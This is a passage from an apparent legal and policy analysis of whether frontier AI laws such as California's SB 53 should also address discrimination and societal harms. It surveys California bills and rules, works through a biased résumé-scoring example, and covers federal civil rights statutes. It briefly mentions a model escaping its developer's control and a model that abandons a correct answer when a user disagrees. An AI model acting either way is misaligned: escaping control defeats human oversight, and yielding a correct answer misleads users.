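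However, the work does not all require the same people. A company needs biologists to test whether a model can help with a pathogen and statisticians to test whether it ranks applicants fairly, and a large frontier developer can hire both. Scarce resources are also an objection to almost any law. Salib (2025) makes this point in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, defending New York's RAISE Act against critics who had predicted that the state's attorney general would lack the means to enforce it well. He replies that all regulators face such limits. Anyone who uses premise 4 to oppose duties on discrimination has to explain why it does not also rule out duties on catastrophes.

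The premise works better as a claim about expertise. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that choosing an agency to administer a law is one of the most annoying parts of legislating, because agencies resist the work and interest groups fight over who should get it. SB 53 sends incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which is a sensible place to report that a model has escaped its developer's control but would be an odd place to send a hiring audit. Lawmakers could give the audit to a civil rights agency instead. That would ease the problem of attention, but it would also create something close to a second law, which is what the narrow position recommends. On this reading, premise 4 helps decide which statute and agency should handle rights duties, but not whether developers should have them.

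### Premise 5: narrow bills pass

Wiener's two bills appear to support the last premise. He told Frazier and colleagues that SB 1047 was a liability law and "didn't fly", so SB 53 became mainly a transparency law. In its September 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047. To meet opponents' concerns, the bill's backers had dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

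Most of these concessions made the bill less burdensome or applied it to fewer companies. SB 1047 had not covered bias either, so this history provides little evidence about the effect of a longer list of harms.

Bills aimed at discrimination offer more direct evidence, and it is mixed. Texas seriously considered HB 1709 only until mid-March 2025. California's legislature passed more than a dozen AI bills in 2024, but people in and around the industry said these failed to stop discrimination by businesses and government (CalMatters, 2024). Colorado enacted a broad law on algorithmic discrimination, but had postponed it by the time of Wiener's interview in October 2025, amid disputes over how to implement it. Rights duties seem hard to pass and implement. However, these measures also covered a very wide range of businesses, so their troubles may not predict how a rights duty would fare if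 it applied only to a few frontier developers.

Salib makes a more practical argument for accepting a narrow bill. Writing in June 2025, when no American law addressed catastrophic AI risk, he predicted that defeating the RAISE Act would probably lead to a worse law or none. This is a good reason to vote for a narrow bill when the alternative is no law, but it doesn't justify drafting a narrow bill when a wider one might pass.

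The claim about courts has less support. A law that makes companies publish information may violate the First Amendment's protection against compelled speech. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, the government has more freedom to require commercial disclosures if they are factual and uncontroversial. Alan Rozenshtein, one of Wiener's interviewers, suggested that SB 53 might pass this test because it mostly requires companies to report what they have already done.

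Wiener's experience with two other laws suggests that what a law makes companies disclose matters more than how many subjects it covers. San Francisco had to repeal his requirement for health warnings on sugary drink advertisements because it was losing in court. But he said courts had rejected the compelled-speech argument against his law requiring large companies to disclose their carbon emissions. A duty to publish the results of a bias test looks more like the emissions law, since it requires data rather than dictating a message as the drinks law did. A duty to publish an opinion on whether a model damages democracy would be easier to attack as controversial.

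Even if narrow bills pass more easily, passing one may make the next less likely. In *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned that legislators who passed SB 1047 would be tempted to say, "Great, AI has been taken care of", and forget about bias, disinformation and privacy. He still supported the bill because he thought its defeat would persuade people that large technology companies always win, which would hurt later efforts.

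California's record after SB 53 gives some reason for optimism, since Newsom signed a range of other AI bills in the same season. A state that legislates on AI every year can leave discrimination to a later bill with some confidence that there will be one. But Wiener noted that Congress had passed almost no significant technology regulation since the 1990s and still had no general data privacy law. If Congress passed a narrow statute, it might not return to the subject for many years, and the statute could also stop the states from filling the gap.

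## The argument that some harms are governed by no one

Supporters of the broad position reject the claim that other laws already cover rights and societal harms. They say that discrimination law rarely applies to developers, and that some societal harms have no identifiable victim who could bring a case.

### What makes a harm societal

In *Beyond the individual*, an article on EU law, Smuha (2021) treats harm as the wrongful setback of an interest and distinguishes three kinds by whose interest is set back. Individual harm affects an interest of an identifiable person. Collective harm is the sum of similar injuries to the members of a group. Societal harm is damage to an interest of society as a whole, beyond that sum.

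Her main example is a biased facial recognition system. A Black man the system wrongly flags suffers individual harm, and a thousand such cases add up to collective harm. But people of every colour, including those the system never scans, have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and the system damages that interest too. Similarly, manipulating some voters harms people who never saw the messages, because they must also live with the result.

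The distinction affects which remedies can work. If a software fault costs five million people $40 each, nobody will sue alone, but a class action, which decides many people's claims in one case, could in principle recover the whole $200 million. A class action can't remedy an unfair election in this way, because the losing side's voters have no financial losses to add up and the winning side's voters may be pleased with the outcome, even though both had the same interest in an honest vote.

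Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, explains in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) why developers have little reason to prevent harm that is spread across many people. His example is a model that writes software and is more likely to add flawed code when the code it is given contains a security flaw. The programmer gets worse software, but the people who suffer most are the customers who later run it and may never have heard of the model. Kolt compares their losses to the damage from carbon emissions, which the producer also imposes on outsiders. A customer who sued would struggle to show that the developer was at fault rather than the programmer who failed to check the code, and most customers would lose too little to make suing worthwhile.

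In Smuha's terms, this is collective harm, because the total is the sum of the customers' losses. Kolt also describes damage that is not a sum of individual losses, such as the gradual erosion of trust in political institutions. A law's definition of harm can exclude such damage. A Canadian bill he examined defined harm as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or an individual's economic loss, so a distorted election would not have counted.

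### Four kinds of gap

People who say that nobody governs a harm may mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

A *rule gap* exists when no law forbids the conduct. A chatbot that nudged millions of users towards one political party, without lying to any of them, would probably break no American law. To show this, a lawyer would have to check every statute and precedent that might apply and find that the conduct lacks an element each one requires. A court decision dismissing a well-argued case for that reason would be stronger evidence. Such a gap isn't always an oversight, because the First Amendment may protect the conduct.

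In a *party gap*, a law forbids the conduct but does not bind the developer. Title VII, for example, restricts how an employer may rank job applicants, but the developer of the underlying model is usually not the employer. The best evidence of a party gap is how statutes define whom they bind and how judges rule when developers ask to be dismissed from a case. The absence of cases against developers is weaker evidence, since plaintiffs may have found employers easier to sue.

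A *remedy gap* remains when the law binds the right party but the people harmed cannot get redress. Smuha describes several causes. Victims may not know that an AI system harmed them or be able to prove it, and their losses may be smaller than the cost of a case. They may also have consented to the use of their data, but their consent does not protect other people whom a company later targets using that data. Researchers could look for a remedy gap by using independent audits to measure how often a harm occurs and comparing that rate with how often victims bring claims and win.

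Finally, an agency may have all the power it needs and not use it, which is an *enforcement gap*. Suppose the FTC received 5,000 credible complaints that a developer had lied about its chatbot's safety and opened no investigation. The gap would be visible in the agency's complaint files, staffing and closed cases. A low number of prosecutions would not be enough to show a gap, because companies might be obeying the law.

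New duties in a frontier statute could close a rule gap or a party gap, but they would do little about an enforcement gap if the same officials had to enforce them. Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, so a duty on bias added to that act would depend on that office's priorities. Anyone who proposes a wider frontier statute as a remedy for idle agencies therefore has to say who would enforce it.

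### The argument step by step

Put in order, the case for the broad position runs as follows:

1. Frontier models cause serious harms that fall short of mass casualties and that victims cannot easily take to court.
2. Only a change to the model itself can correct some of these harms.
3. No other law requires the developer to make that change.
4. Law on frontier developers should therefore require it.

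Much of the evidence that scholars offer for the first step concerns AI other than frontier models. Smuha writes about facial recognition, voter profiling and software in public offices. Kolt relies heavily on the example of algorithms that choose what people see on social media. A frontier model might do more damage than those algorithms because it can write a message for each reader instead of choosing among existing posts, but the older evidence cannot establish that it would.

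One of Kolt's cases does involve a leading general-purpose model of its time. After ChatGPT was released in 2022, Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, received a flood of answers that looked reliable but were often wrong. It could not check them one by one, so it banned answers written by ChatGPT. The flood harmed a resource that many people shared, but the harm was modest, and the forum could respond without help from the law.

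There is also a tension in the first step between how well a harm is documented and how likely it is to be ungoverned. Discrimination is among the best documented harms, but the law already forbids much of it, so any gap must concern who is responsible, whether victims can be compensated, or whether agencies enforce the law. A slow shift in political opinion is more likely to be covered by no rule, but it is much harder to demonstrate outside an experiment. Kolt thinks fairness and privacy have received far more attention and resources than threats to democratic institutions. His article therefore gives more support to a duty on manipulation than to a duty on bias.

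The word "only" makes the second step too strong, because a programmer can scan a model's code for flaws and an employer can remove names from CVs before ranking them. But the developer can often correct the fault most cheaply. Suppose 10,000 companies build products on one model, and each would have to spend $5,000 to find and work around the same flaw. Together they would spend $50 million, whereas the developer might remove the flaw once for $2 million. Kolt adds that developers usually have specialist safety teams, which many of their customers lack. He also cites a precedent from conventional software, in which a single vulnerability in a widely used framework exposed the financial records of 143 million consumers in 2017.

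Some harms may also be visible only to the developer. If forty large employers ranked applicants with the same model, and it marked down the same people each time, some of them would be shut out of all forty firms. Each employer would see only its own rejections, which might look reasonable. The developer could test for this pattern before release, though it would need to know roughly how employers would use the model.

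Other harms cannot be corrected at a single point. Smuha describes a problem of "many hands" at three levels: different companies may supply the parts of an AI system, several people within an organisation may shape how it uses the system, and many organisations may use similar systems at once. If the damage comes from the combination, changing one model may achieve little. The second step is therefore plausible for flaws that a model introduces into every product built on it, but weak for harms that arise mainly from how organisations use the model.

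The third step holds only if no other law imposes an effective duty covering the harm in question. Each statute has to be checked, because a law can appear to bind developers without doing so. Under the draft of the EU's AI Act that Kolt examined, responsibility for a general-purpose system could pass to a company that substantially modified it. A developer could also escape the rules for high-risk systems by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions. The EU later rewrote its rules for general-purpose models.

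In 2024 California considered a bill that would have weakened the third step. AB 2930, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required developers of automated decision tools to assess the tools' impact and send the results to the state's Civil Rights Department. It also set a fine of $25,000 for each violation of its ban on discriminatory AI. According to KQED, the bill originally covered housing, finance, insurance and health care, but a Senate committee limited it to employment, where two state agencies were already drafting rules. This kept the part that overlapped most with other law and removed much of what might have filled a gap. Bauer-Kahan then withdrew the bill. Even the full version might have covered only the software vendor, since the company that makes a hiring tool often did not train the model inside it.

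### Why a shared problem may stay unregulated

Legislators and agencies may leave a gap open even when they agree that the problem is serious. William Buzbee, a law professor, attributes this to what he calls the regulatory commons. He adapts the tragedy of the commons, in which many herders share a pasture and none has enough reason to protect it, to officials who share an opportunity to regulate. The problem arises when many officials could act, none has primary responsibility, and their territories do not match the causes and effects of the harm.

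With biased hiring software, the developer may be in California, the employer in Texas and the applicant in Ohio. Federal agencies, state civil rights agencies and several attorneys general could each deal with part of the problem. Campaigners do not know whom to approach, so they divide their efforts, and each regulator sees less demand for action than there is. The public is unlikely to blame any one regulator for doing nothing. An official who does act cannot control the others, whose decisions may make the new rule ineffective. Buzbee expects long periods of neglect, with occasional and sometimes strict regulation after an event the public sees as a crisis.

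This explanation fits California only in part. Senator Wiener, in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), counted more than 50 AI bills at the start of that year's session and about 30 still moving in August, so the legislature does not appear to have neglected AI. Bills on election deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material passed, while the discrimination bill, AB 2930, failed. Buzbee would predict roughly this result, because the victims of biased software are scattered and often unaware of the bias. But lobbying explains the failure at least as well. KQED reported that nearly 100 companies from many industries opposed the bill, including an insurer, a drug company and a dating app.

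If Buzbee is right, the natural remedy is to give one regulator clear responsibility for these harms, though it need not be the regulator that handles frontier catastrophes.

### Whether the answer is a frontier law

The fourth step does not follow from the other three. They show at most that developers should have a duty, which legislators could put in a civil rights act, a privacy act or a law on chatbots. Wiener made a version of this argument to Representative Lofgren in August 2024. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, she had objected that SB 1047 neglected "demonstrable" risks such as misinformation, discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes. Wiener answered that California considers proposals one by one and rarely expects a single bill to solve a whole problem, and he listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature.

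AB 2930 was on Wiener's list, and it failed within weeks. The reply is a good reason to keep a frontier bill narrow if the other bills pass, but it does nothing for victims of a harm whose bill fails. It is also weaker in Congress, which, as Wiener noted, often passes large packages where California passes separate bills. Congress may not return to the subject for years.

Kolt gives defenders of separate laws some support. He recommends a portfolio of regulatory strategies that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, rather than a single institutional framework. Adding every serious harm to one frontier statute would make protection against all of them depend on the same definitions, enforcer and court challenges.

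Vagueness is a more basic objection. A developer can count deaths and estimate property damage but cannot easily tell when it has harmed democracy. American courts can strike down a penal law that fails to give fair notice of what it forbids. A loose ban on "societal harm" could also be abused by an official who disliked a company's politics. Smuha accepts that abstract interests are harder to measure than oil spills and that compliance standards need verifiable criteria. She replies that researchers can break such interests into concrete parts, as the World Justice Project does in its index of the rule of law across countries.

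An index of this kind can help governments monitor a trend, but it is a poor basis for a fine. If a country's score fell by two points in a year, the index would not show how much of the fall one developer's model caused. Smuha's other proposals avoid this difficulty because they regulate procedure. Drawing on environmental law, she suggests mandatory impact assessments that the public can read and comment on, and an agency that collects independent information about AI's effects. An official can tell whether a company published an assessment without proving that the company damaged society. SB 53 already takes this approach to safety frameworks.

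She also proposes letting any member of society challenge certain public decisions about AI without showing personal harm. This rule would be difficult to copy in American federal courts, which generally require plaintiffs to have suffered a concrete injury of their own.

The vagueness objection is therefore much stronger against a general ban on societal harm than against a duty to run specified tests. A law could require a developer to report the results of the name-swapping test on CVs, or how often its model abandons a correct answer because a user disagrees. Such tests would cover only the harms legislators had foreseen, and passing them would not prove that a model was harmless.

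### Who makes the argument

Many critics of narrow statutes do not fully hold the broad position. Lofgren asked Wiener to set SB 1047 aside for further study rather than widen it. She welcomed the bill's defeat and said the federal government should handle the issue (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Alex Hanna, head of research at the nonprofit Distributed AI Research, told reporters that California had concentrated too much on existential risk and too little on specific forms of discrimination. But she preferred a ban on facial recognition in criminal investigations and standards for contractors' technology, which would mostly restrict particular uses of AI. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which had lobbied for AB 2930, saw "gaping holes" in the state's AI rules but still called the passage of SB 1047 important progress.

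Consumer groups were similarly divided over the federal proposals of 2026. In June, Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (2026) criticised that proposal for failing to protect people's data, finances and livelihoods, and urged Congress to take up bipartisan bills already introduced. In September, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations called for binding government safety standards and independent audits of advanced AI in a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They focused on catastrophic risk and requested no duties on discrimination or privacy, though they mentioned child safety rules for chatbots as another measure that deserved attention. They also wanted states to remain free to go further than Congress.

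Some Democrats in Congress have addressed the two subjects in separate proposals. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House member's draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, and a framework for catastrophic risks released the same day by the Senate Commerce Committee's top Democrat. The House draft is meant to fill a gap in legal remedies and would not require redefining catastrophe.

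Civil rights groups come closest to the broad position. In July 2026 The Leadership Conference (2026), a coalition of more than 240 organisations, told a House Democratic commission that civil rights protections should be the foundation of any comprehensive AI law. It asked for mandatory bias testing, a statutory guarantee of disparate impact liability and no preemption. After a Senate committee considered several technology bills in August, The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026) called the session a missed opportunity and sought transparency from companies "building and using AI", which would include developers. Yet the coalition's president had also joined members of Congress in December 2025 to promote a separate bill, the AI Civil Rights Act. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2025), the bill would prohibit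 developing or using discriminatory AI tools and require independent audits. If the bill's definition of development covered companies that train general-purpose models, it could close the party gap for discrimination without changing a catastrophe statute.

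## California's separate laws for catastrophe, automated decisions and privacy

California is the best place to test the claim that other laws cover the harms a catastrophe statute leaves out. It enacted the first such statute, SB 53, and it also has a broad employment discrimination law, a general privacy act and two agencies that have written rules on automated decisions. If these laws leave gaps for frontier models, the gaps are probably larger in states with fewer laws.

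### What each law requires

| Law | Harm | Whom it binds | Main duties | Enforcer | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Frontier developers | Publish safety frameworks and model reports; report incidents | Attorney General | January 1, 2026 |
| Civil Rights Council rules | Job discrimination | Employers and their agents | Avoid automated systems that discriminate; keep records for four years | Civil Rights Department; private lawsuits | October 1, 2025 |
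| Privacy agency's rules on automated decisions | Important decisions that people cannot see or challenge | Larger businesses that use the technology | Notice, explanation, and a right to opt out or appeal | Privacy agency; Attorney General | January 1, 2026, with these duties due from January 1, 2027 |
| Consumer Privacy Act | Misuse of personal information | Larger businesses that collect it | Disclose, correct or delete it on request | Privacy agency; Attorney General; private lawsuits for some data breaches | January 1, 2020 |
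| AB 2013 | Secrecy about training data | Developers of generative AI | Publish a summary of the data | None named; the Attorney General could use unfair competition law | January 1, 2026 |

The Civil Rights Council writes rules under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act, which covers employers with at least five employees. Its rules clarify that an employer can break the act by using an automated system that discriminates, whether the system makes the decision or only helps a human make it. They do not create a new kind of discrimination. The rules don't require employers to test systems for bias, but a court can consider whether an employer tested, how good the tests were and what the employer did about the results.

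The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules cover decisions about jobs, housing, lending, education and health care, but only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. A business avoids the rules if a person who understands the system's output considers it alongside other information and has the authority to decide differently. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, which would have brought in many more hiring tools.

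The agency enforces the Consumer Privacy Act, which the legislature is still extending. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains that a new law, SB 923, lets people ask a business to delete information it collected about them from other sources, as well as from them directly. That could matter to AI developers, which gather much of their training data from third parties, but the act exempts much publicly available information.

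Apart from SB 53, only AB 2013 was written specifically for companies that build AI models. It requires them to describe their training data in general terms, including whether the data contain personal information. This summary might help a researcher guess why a model is biased, but the law does not require the developer to check whether the model is biased or to correct it.

The privacy rules come closest to imposing a duty on developers. A business that uses personal information to train technology for important decisions must assess the risks, and this can apply even if another company will make the decisions. The rule clearly covers a company training a résumé scorer, but it less clearly covers one training a general-purpose model, because customers may use that model for thousands of things besides hiring.

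### How AB 1018 shrank and then died

Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan withdrew AB 2930 in 2024 and introduced a successor, AB 1018, in February 2025. EPIC, a privacy group, joined 47 other organisations in a letter supporting AB 1018, and later compared the bill to Colorado's AI law in its statement *Strong Bill Protecting Consumers from Harms of Automated Decision Systems* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill in June by 50 votes to 16.

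AB 1018 covered automated systems that produce a score, classification or recommendation used in an important decision about a person. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025), developers would have had to assess new systems before release and every year afterwards, including for potential disparate impact. Deployers would have had to tell people about the system and let them correct errors and appeal. Public agencies could have sought up to $25,000 for each violation. The bill aimed to prevent harm, as SB 53 does for catastrophes, and it went further in one respect, because SB 53 prescribes no particular test.

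AB 1018 also covered far more organisations than SB 53. Deployers would have included counties, courts, hospitals and universities as well as private employers. According to the Senate analysis, local agencies might have faced costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The University of California's health system expected to spend $42 million at first and about $24 million a year after that. The State Water Board complained that the bill might cover its Excel workbooks.

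Those figures came from bodies that would have had to comply, and several assumed a broad reading of the bill. The state Department of Justice, which would have helped enforce it, expected to need at most $2.5 million. But the courts raised an objection that better drafting might not have solved. Nonprofits, universities and the state of Virginia developed some of the risk assessment tools that the courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The analysis warned that these developers had little financial reason to meet California's requirements, so the courts might lose the tools. The Judicial Council of California's *Senate Floor Alert* (2025) supported the bill's aim but opposed the bill unless it was amended, arguing that it overlooked existing safeguards.

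Private opponents included the Consumer Technology Association and the American Staffing Association. On September 5, 2025, the Senate narrowed the bill by exempting generative AI systems, among other changes. A week later, Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill until 2026. CalMatters counted more than 70 opponents at that point. In her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025), she said the delay would allow more talks with interested groups and the governor's office. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributed the delay partly to industry's concerns.

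The bill returned on August 21, 2026, ten days before the session ended, without its most important duties on developers. OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), an analysis by an Orange County business group, explains that the new version no longer required impact assessments or third-party audits. Developers mainly had to give deployers instructions and technical information. Several of the deployers' duties now applied only if a decision went against the person, and the deadline for some notices had grown from five days to 30. The right to opt out of an automated decision had already been removed in 2025, as successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1018* show. OCBC called the changes meaningful improvements but still opposed the bill because it would add more compliance requirements and the risk of lawsuits.

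The exemption for generative AI is the change that matters most for frontier models. The text of August 28, 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1018*, exempts a generative system unless it is "intended or advertised" for evaluating people to make important decisions about them. The bill would have covered a developer that sold its own hiring product, but probably not one that sold access to a general-purpose model and left hiring out of its marketing.

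The exemption may also have released some employers from the bill's duties on deployers, which applied only to covered systems. An employer that pasted résumés into a general chatbot and asked for a ranking might have owed applicants no notice or appeal under the bill, though it would still have had to follow the Civil Rights Council's rules.

AB 1018 did not become law. California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, kept by one of the bill's opponents, records that it failed to pass the Senate by the deadline. The Senate does not appear to have held a final vote. The bill was ready for one on August 30, but California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026) for the last day of the session lists no action on it. Because 2026 was the second year of a two-year session, supporters would need to introduce a new bill.

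By 2026 the bill mostly regulated deployers, so passing it that year would have helped people who received unfavorable automated decisions but done little to make frontier developers test their models for bias.

### SB 7 and the narrower law that replaced it

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, would have required employers to tell workers and applicants about the automated decision systems they used, and barred employers from relying on software alone to discipline or fire someone. The legislature passed it in 2025, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that October. He objected that the notice requirements would apply even to businesses using harmless tools, and he wanted to see how well the privacy agency's new rules worked before signing another law on the subject.

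McNerney tried again with SB 947, and Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes its main provisions. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If the employer relies primarily on such a system, a human must corroborate the output, and the employer must tell the employee afterwards and, if asked, describe the data used. The law also forbids employers from using software to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then acting against them.

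These provisions cover people who already have jobs, so a rule about dismissal does not help an applicant whom software ranks last. They also place no duties on the developer of the underlying model.

Union support may explain why SB 947 succeeded where AB 1018 failed. According to WilmerHale, the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947 and the business group CalChamber led the opposition. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that unions presented Newsom with nine AI bills and said his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. Newsom signed seven of them. AB 1018 had a union sponsor too, the Service Employees International Union, but it would have imposed costs on hospitals, counties and courts as well as employers.

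Newsom signed at least one bill that same day that places a duty on developers. According to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), developers of clinical decision tools must take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias. California was therefore willing to make developers address bias in a specific kind of product, but it has no similar duty for hiring software or general-purpose models.

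### Whether the catastrophe law crowded out the discrimination bills

The order of events in 2025 seems to count against the narrow position. Bauer-Kahan shelved AB 1018 on September 12, Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, and he vetoed SB 7 two weeks later. If work on a catastrophe law made legislators complacent about other harms, as Gary Marcus had feared, the narrow position would have a serious drawback even if its legal reasoning were correct.

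This explanation does not fit 2024 or 2026 well. In 2024 the discrimination bill, AB 2930, failed, but so did the catastrophe bill, SB 1047, so AB 2930 cannot have lost out to a successful catastrophe law. In 2026 McNerney's bill on automated firing became law even though a catastrophe law, SB 53, was already in force. Three years are too few to establish a pattern, but success for one kind of bill did not reliably come with failure for the other.

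The two kinds of bill did not have separate and hostile sponsors in the legislature. Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, voted for AB 1018 in the Senate Judiciary Committee. He also voted for SB 947 in committee, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 947* (2026). Bauer-Kahan chaired the Assembly committee that approved SB 53 by 10 votes to 0. In 2026 she and McNerney wrote a pair of laws to set up voluntary outside reviews of AI, according to the Office of Senator McNerney's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026). Her law creates a registry of AI auditors, and his sets up a process for approving organisations that assess large models.

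AB 1018 moved to the inactive file in September 2025 at Wiener's request, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, but the request was most likely a formality. Bauer-Kahan had announced the bill's pause the day before, and an Assembly bill needs a senator to handle it on the Senate floor.

The exemption for generative AI is harder to dismiss as a sign that the two bills were linked. The Senate added it to AB 1018 on September 5, 2025, the same date as the amended version of SB 53 that went to Bauer-Kahan's committee. Legislators might have decided that frontier developers should answer to one law and users of scoring software to another. However, many bills are amended at the same time near the end of a session, and the Senate analysis describes the exemption only as a way to narrow AB 1018. Private bargaining could have linked the two bills, but no public evidence shows that it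 did.

The difference in scope explains more. SB 53 applied to a handful of developers, while AB 1018 applied to much of the state's economy and government. Anthropic, one of the developers covered by SB 53, supported it, and the Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to 0. But Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted further amendments. SB 53 still required companies to publish safety plans after it lost its audits, but removing AB 1018's assessments took out the part that would have made developers look for bias.

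There is better evidence that agency rules displaced the discrimination bills. Senators narrowed AB 2930 to employment even though two agencies were already writing employment rules. Newsom cited the privacy agency's rules when he vetoed SB 7. Opponents of AB 1018 argued that existing rules were enough or that businesses already faced too many. Defenders of the narrow position can call this a success, since agencies updated older laws for AI while the legislature argued. But the agencies worked within statutes written mainly for employers and for businesses that handle personal information. Their rules gave applicants more protection but did not create a general duty on frontier developers to test for bias.

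California's record therefore supports the claim that the two subjects moved separately, but only weakly supports the claim that one crowded out the other. It also suggests that separate treatment is risky for a broad discrimination bill, which must pass on its own despite opposition from those it would regulate.

### A biased hiring tool under each law

Suppose a software vendor uses a frontier developer's model, to which it has bought access, to build a tool that scores résumés from 0 to 100. A California retailer buys the tool and uses it on its next 1,000 applicants, half of whom are women. The tool lowers scores for gaps in work history, and the retailer's recruiter reads only résumés that score at least 70. The retailer interviews 200 men (40 per cent) and 120 women (24 per cent), so women get interviews at three-fifths of the men's rate. American agencies have traditionally treated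 a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign of disparate impact.

SB 53 requires the developer to publish a report on the model that includes its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. One restriction might be that customers not let the model make hiring decisions alone. But the act doesn't require anyone to test the model on résumés, and it doesn't give a rejected applicant a claim against any of the three companies.

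AB 2013 requires the developer to publish a summary of its training data. If the vendor has fine-tuned the model, it may have to publish one too. The applicant would not learn from either summary that the tool penalises gaps in employment, because a description of the training data may not show how the model behaves.

The retailer's main legal risk comes from the Fair Employment and Housing Act and the Civil Rights Council's rules. A rejected woman can complain to the Civil Rights Department and, once she has permission to sue, take the retailer to court. She would use the difference in interview rates to argue that the tool has a disparate impact. If the retailer never tested the tool, she can use that against the retailer. The retailer must keep the relevant records for four years, which should let her lawyers calculate the interview rates. But she has seen only her own rejection and may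 have no reason to suspect the software.

The privacy agency's rules could help with that difficulty if the Consumer Privacy Act covers the retailer, for example because its annual revenue exceeds about $27 million. No human looked at the résumés that scored below 70, so the tool replaced human judgment for those applicants. From January 1, 2027, the retailer would have to tell applicants about the tool before using it and explain on request how it produced their results. If the recruiter instead read every résumé and could overrule the scores, these duties might not apply.

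The right to opt out is less certain. An employer can refuse it if the tool only assesses how well people would do the job, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The retailer in this example has never measured the tool's effect on women, so it may wrongly believe that it qualifies for this exception. If it breaks the rules, the privacy agency or the Attorney General can act, but the applicant cannot sue over the missing notice. She can use the Consumer Privacy Act to request her personal information, which might include her score but not the scores of the other 999 applicants.

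SB 947 would give her nothing, because she never became an employee.

The early September 2025 version of AB 1018 would have required an assessment of the vendor's tool for disparate impact before anyone used it. That assessment might have revealed the penalty for employment gaps. The final version dropped this requirement, but would have given the applicant a notice within 30 days of her rejection and a way to ask which factors had counted most. If the answer was a two-year gap in her work history, she might have realised that other women were losing interviews for the same reason. The frontier developer would probably have had no obligations because of the exemption for generative AI.

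Under current law, the retailer can be liable to the applicant, and it may respond by changing the cut-off score or cancelling its contract. Nobody has to tell the developer about the problem, and the developer has no specific duty to look for it in the next version of the model. The applicant may also be able to sue the vendor, depending largely on whether the vendor counts as the retailer's agent.

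## Why civil rights and privacy law seldom reach the model developer

The rejected applicant in the California example has a plausible claim against the retailer and an uncertain one against the software vendor. Her position would be much the same under federal law. The main civil rights statutes mostly apply to those with a role in providing a job, a loan or a home, and a company that trains a general-purpose model usually has no such role.

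### Whom the statutes bind

Title VII binds employment agencies, trade unions, and employers with at least 15 employees. An employment agency is anyone who regularly finds workers for employers or jobs for workers. The law defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination use similar words.

In the hiring example, the retailer is an employer. The vendor has a contract with the retailer and might be its agent. The developer has a contract only with the vendor. It does not employ the applicants or find workers for anyone, and it may not know that the retailer exists. To hold the developer liable under Title VII, a court would have to treat it as an indirect agent of the retailer.

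The Equal Credit Opportunity Act binds creditors, mainly those who regularly extend credit or arrange for others to extend it. A federal regulation adds anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions, for example by setting a loan's terms. That could cover a company that scores borrowers and sets interest rates for a partner bank. The definition is a poor fit for the developer of the model used to produce the scores, because the developer chooses neither the borrowers nor the terms.

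The act does put some indirect pressure on developers. It requires a lender to give a rejected borrower specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2023 guidance that lenders using AI had no special exemption from this duty (Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera, *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?*, 2025). A lender that cannot explain a model's output therefore has a legal reason to avoid the model.

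The Fair Housing Act has the widest reach, because part of it applies to everyone. For example, nobody may make a dwelling unavailable to a person because of race. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, Black and Hispanic tenants with housing vouchers sued a company that scored rental applicants for landlords. A federal judge in Massachusetts let their housing claims proceed in 2023, and the company settled the next year for about $2.3 million. A tenant could in principle bring a similar claim against a model developer. But she would have to show that the developer's own conduct made the apartment unavailable to her, even though the landlord chose the cutoff and another company designed the score.

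Most of these gaps exist because the laws do not bind the developer. Insurance also has a gap in the rules themselves. Brennen and colleagues found that most states let insurers use data that correlates with a protected trait, so in those states a customer may have no claim against anyone.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

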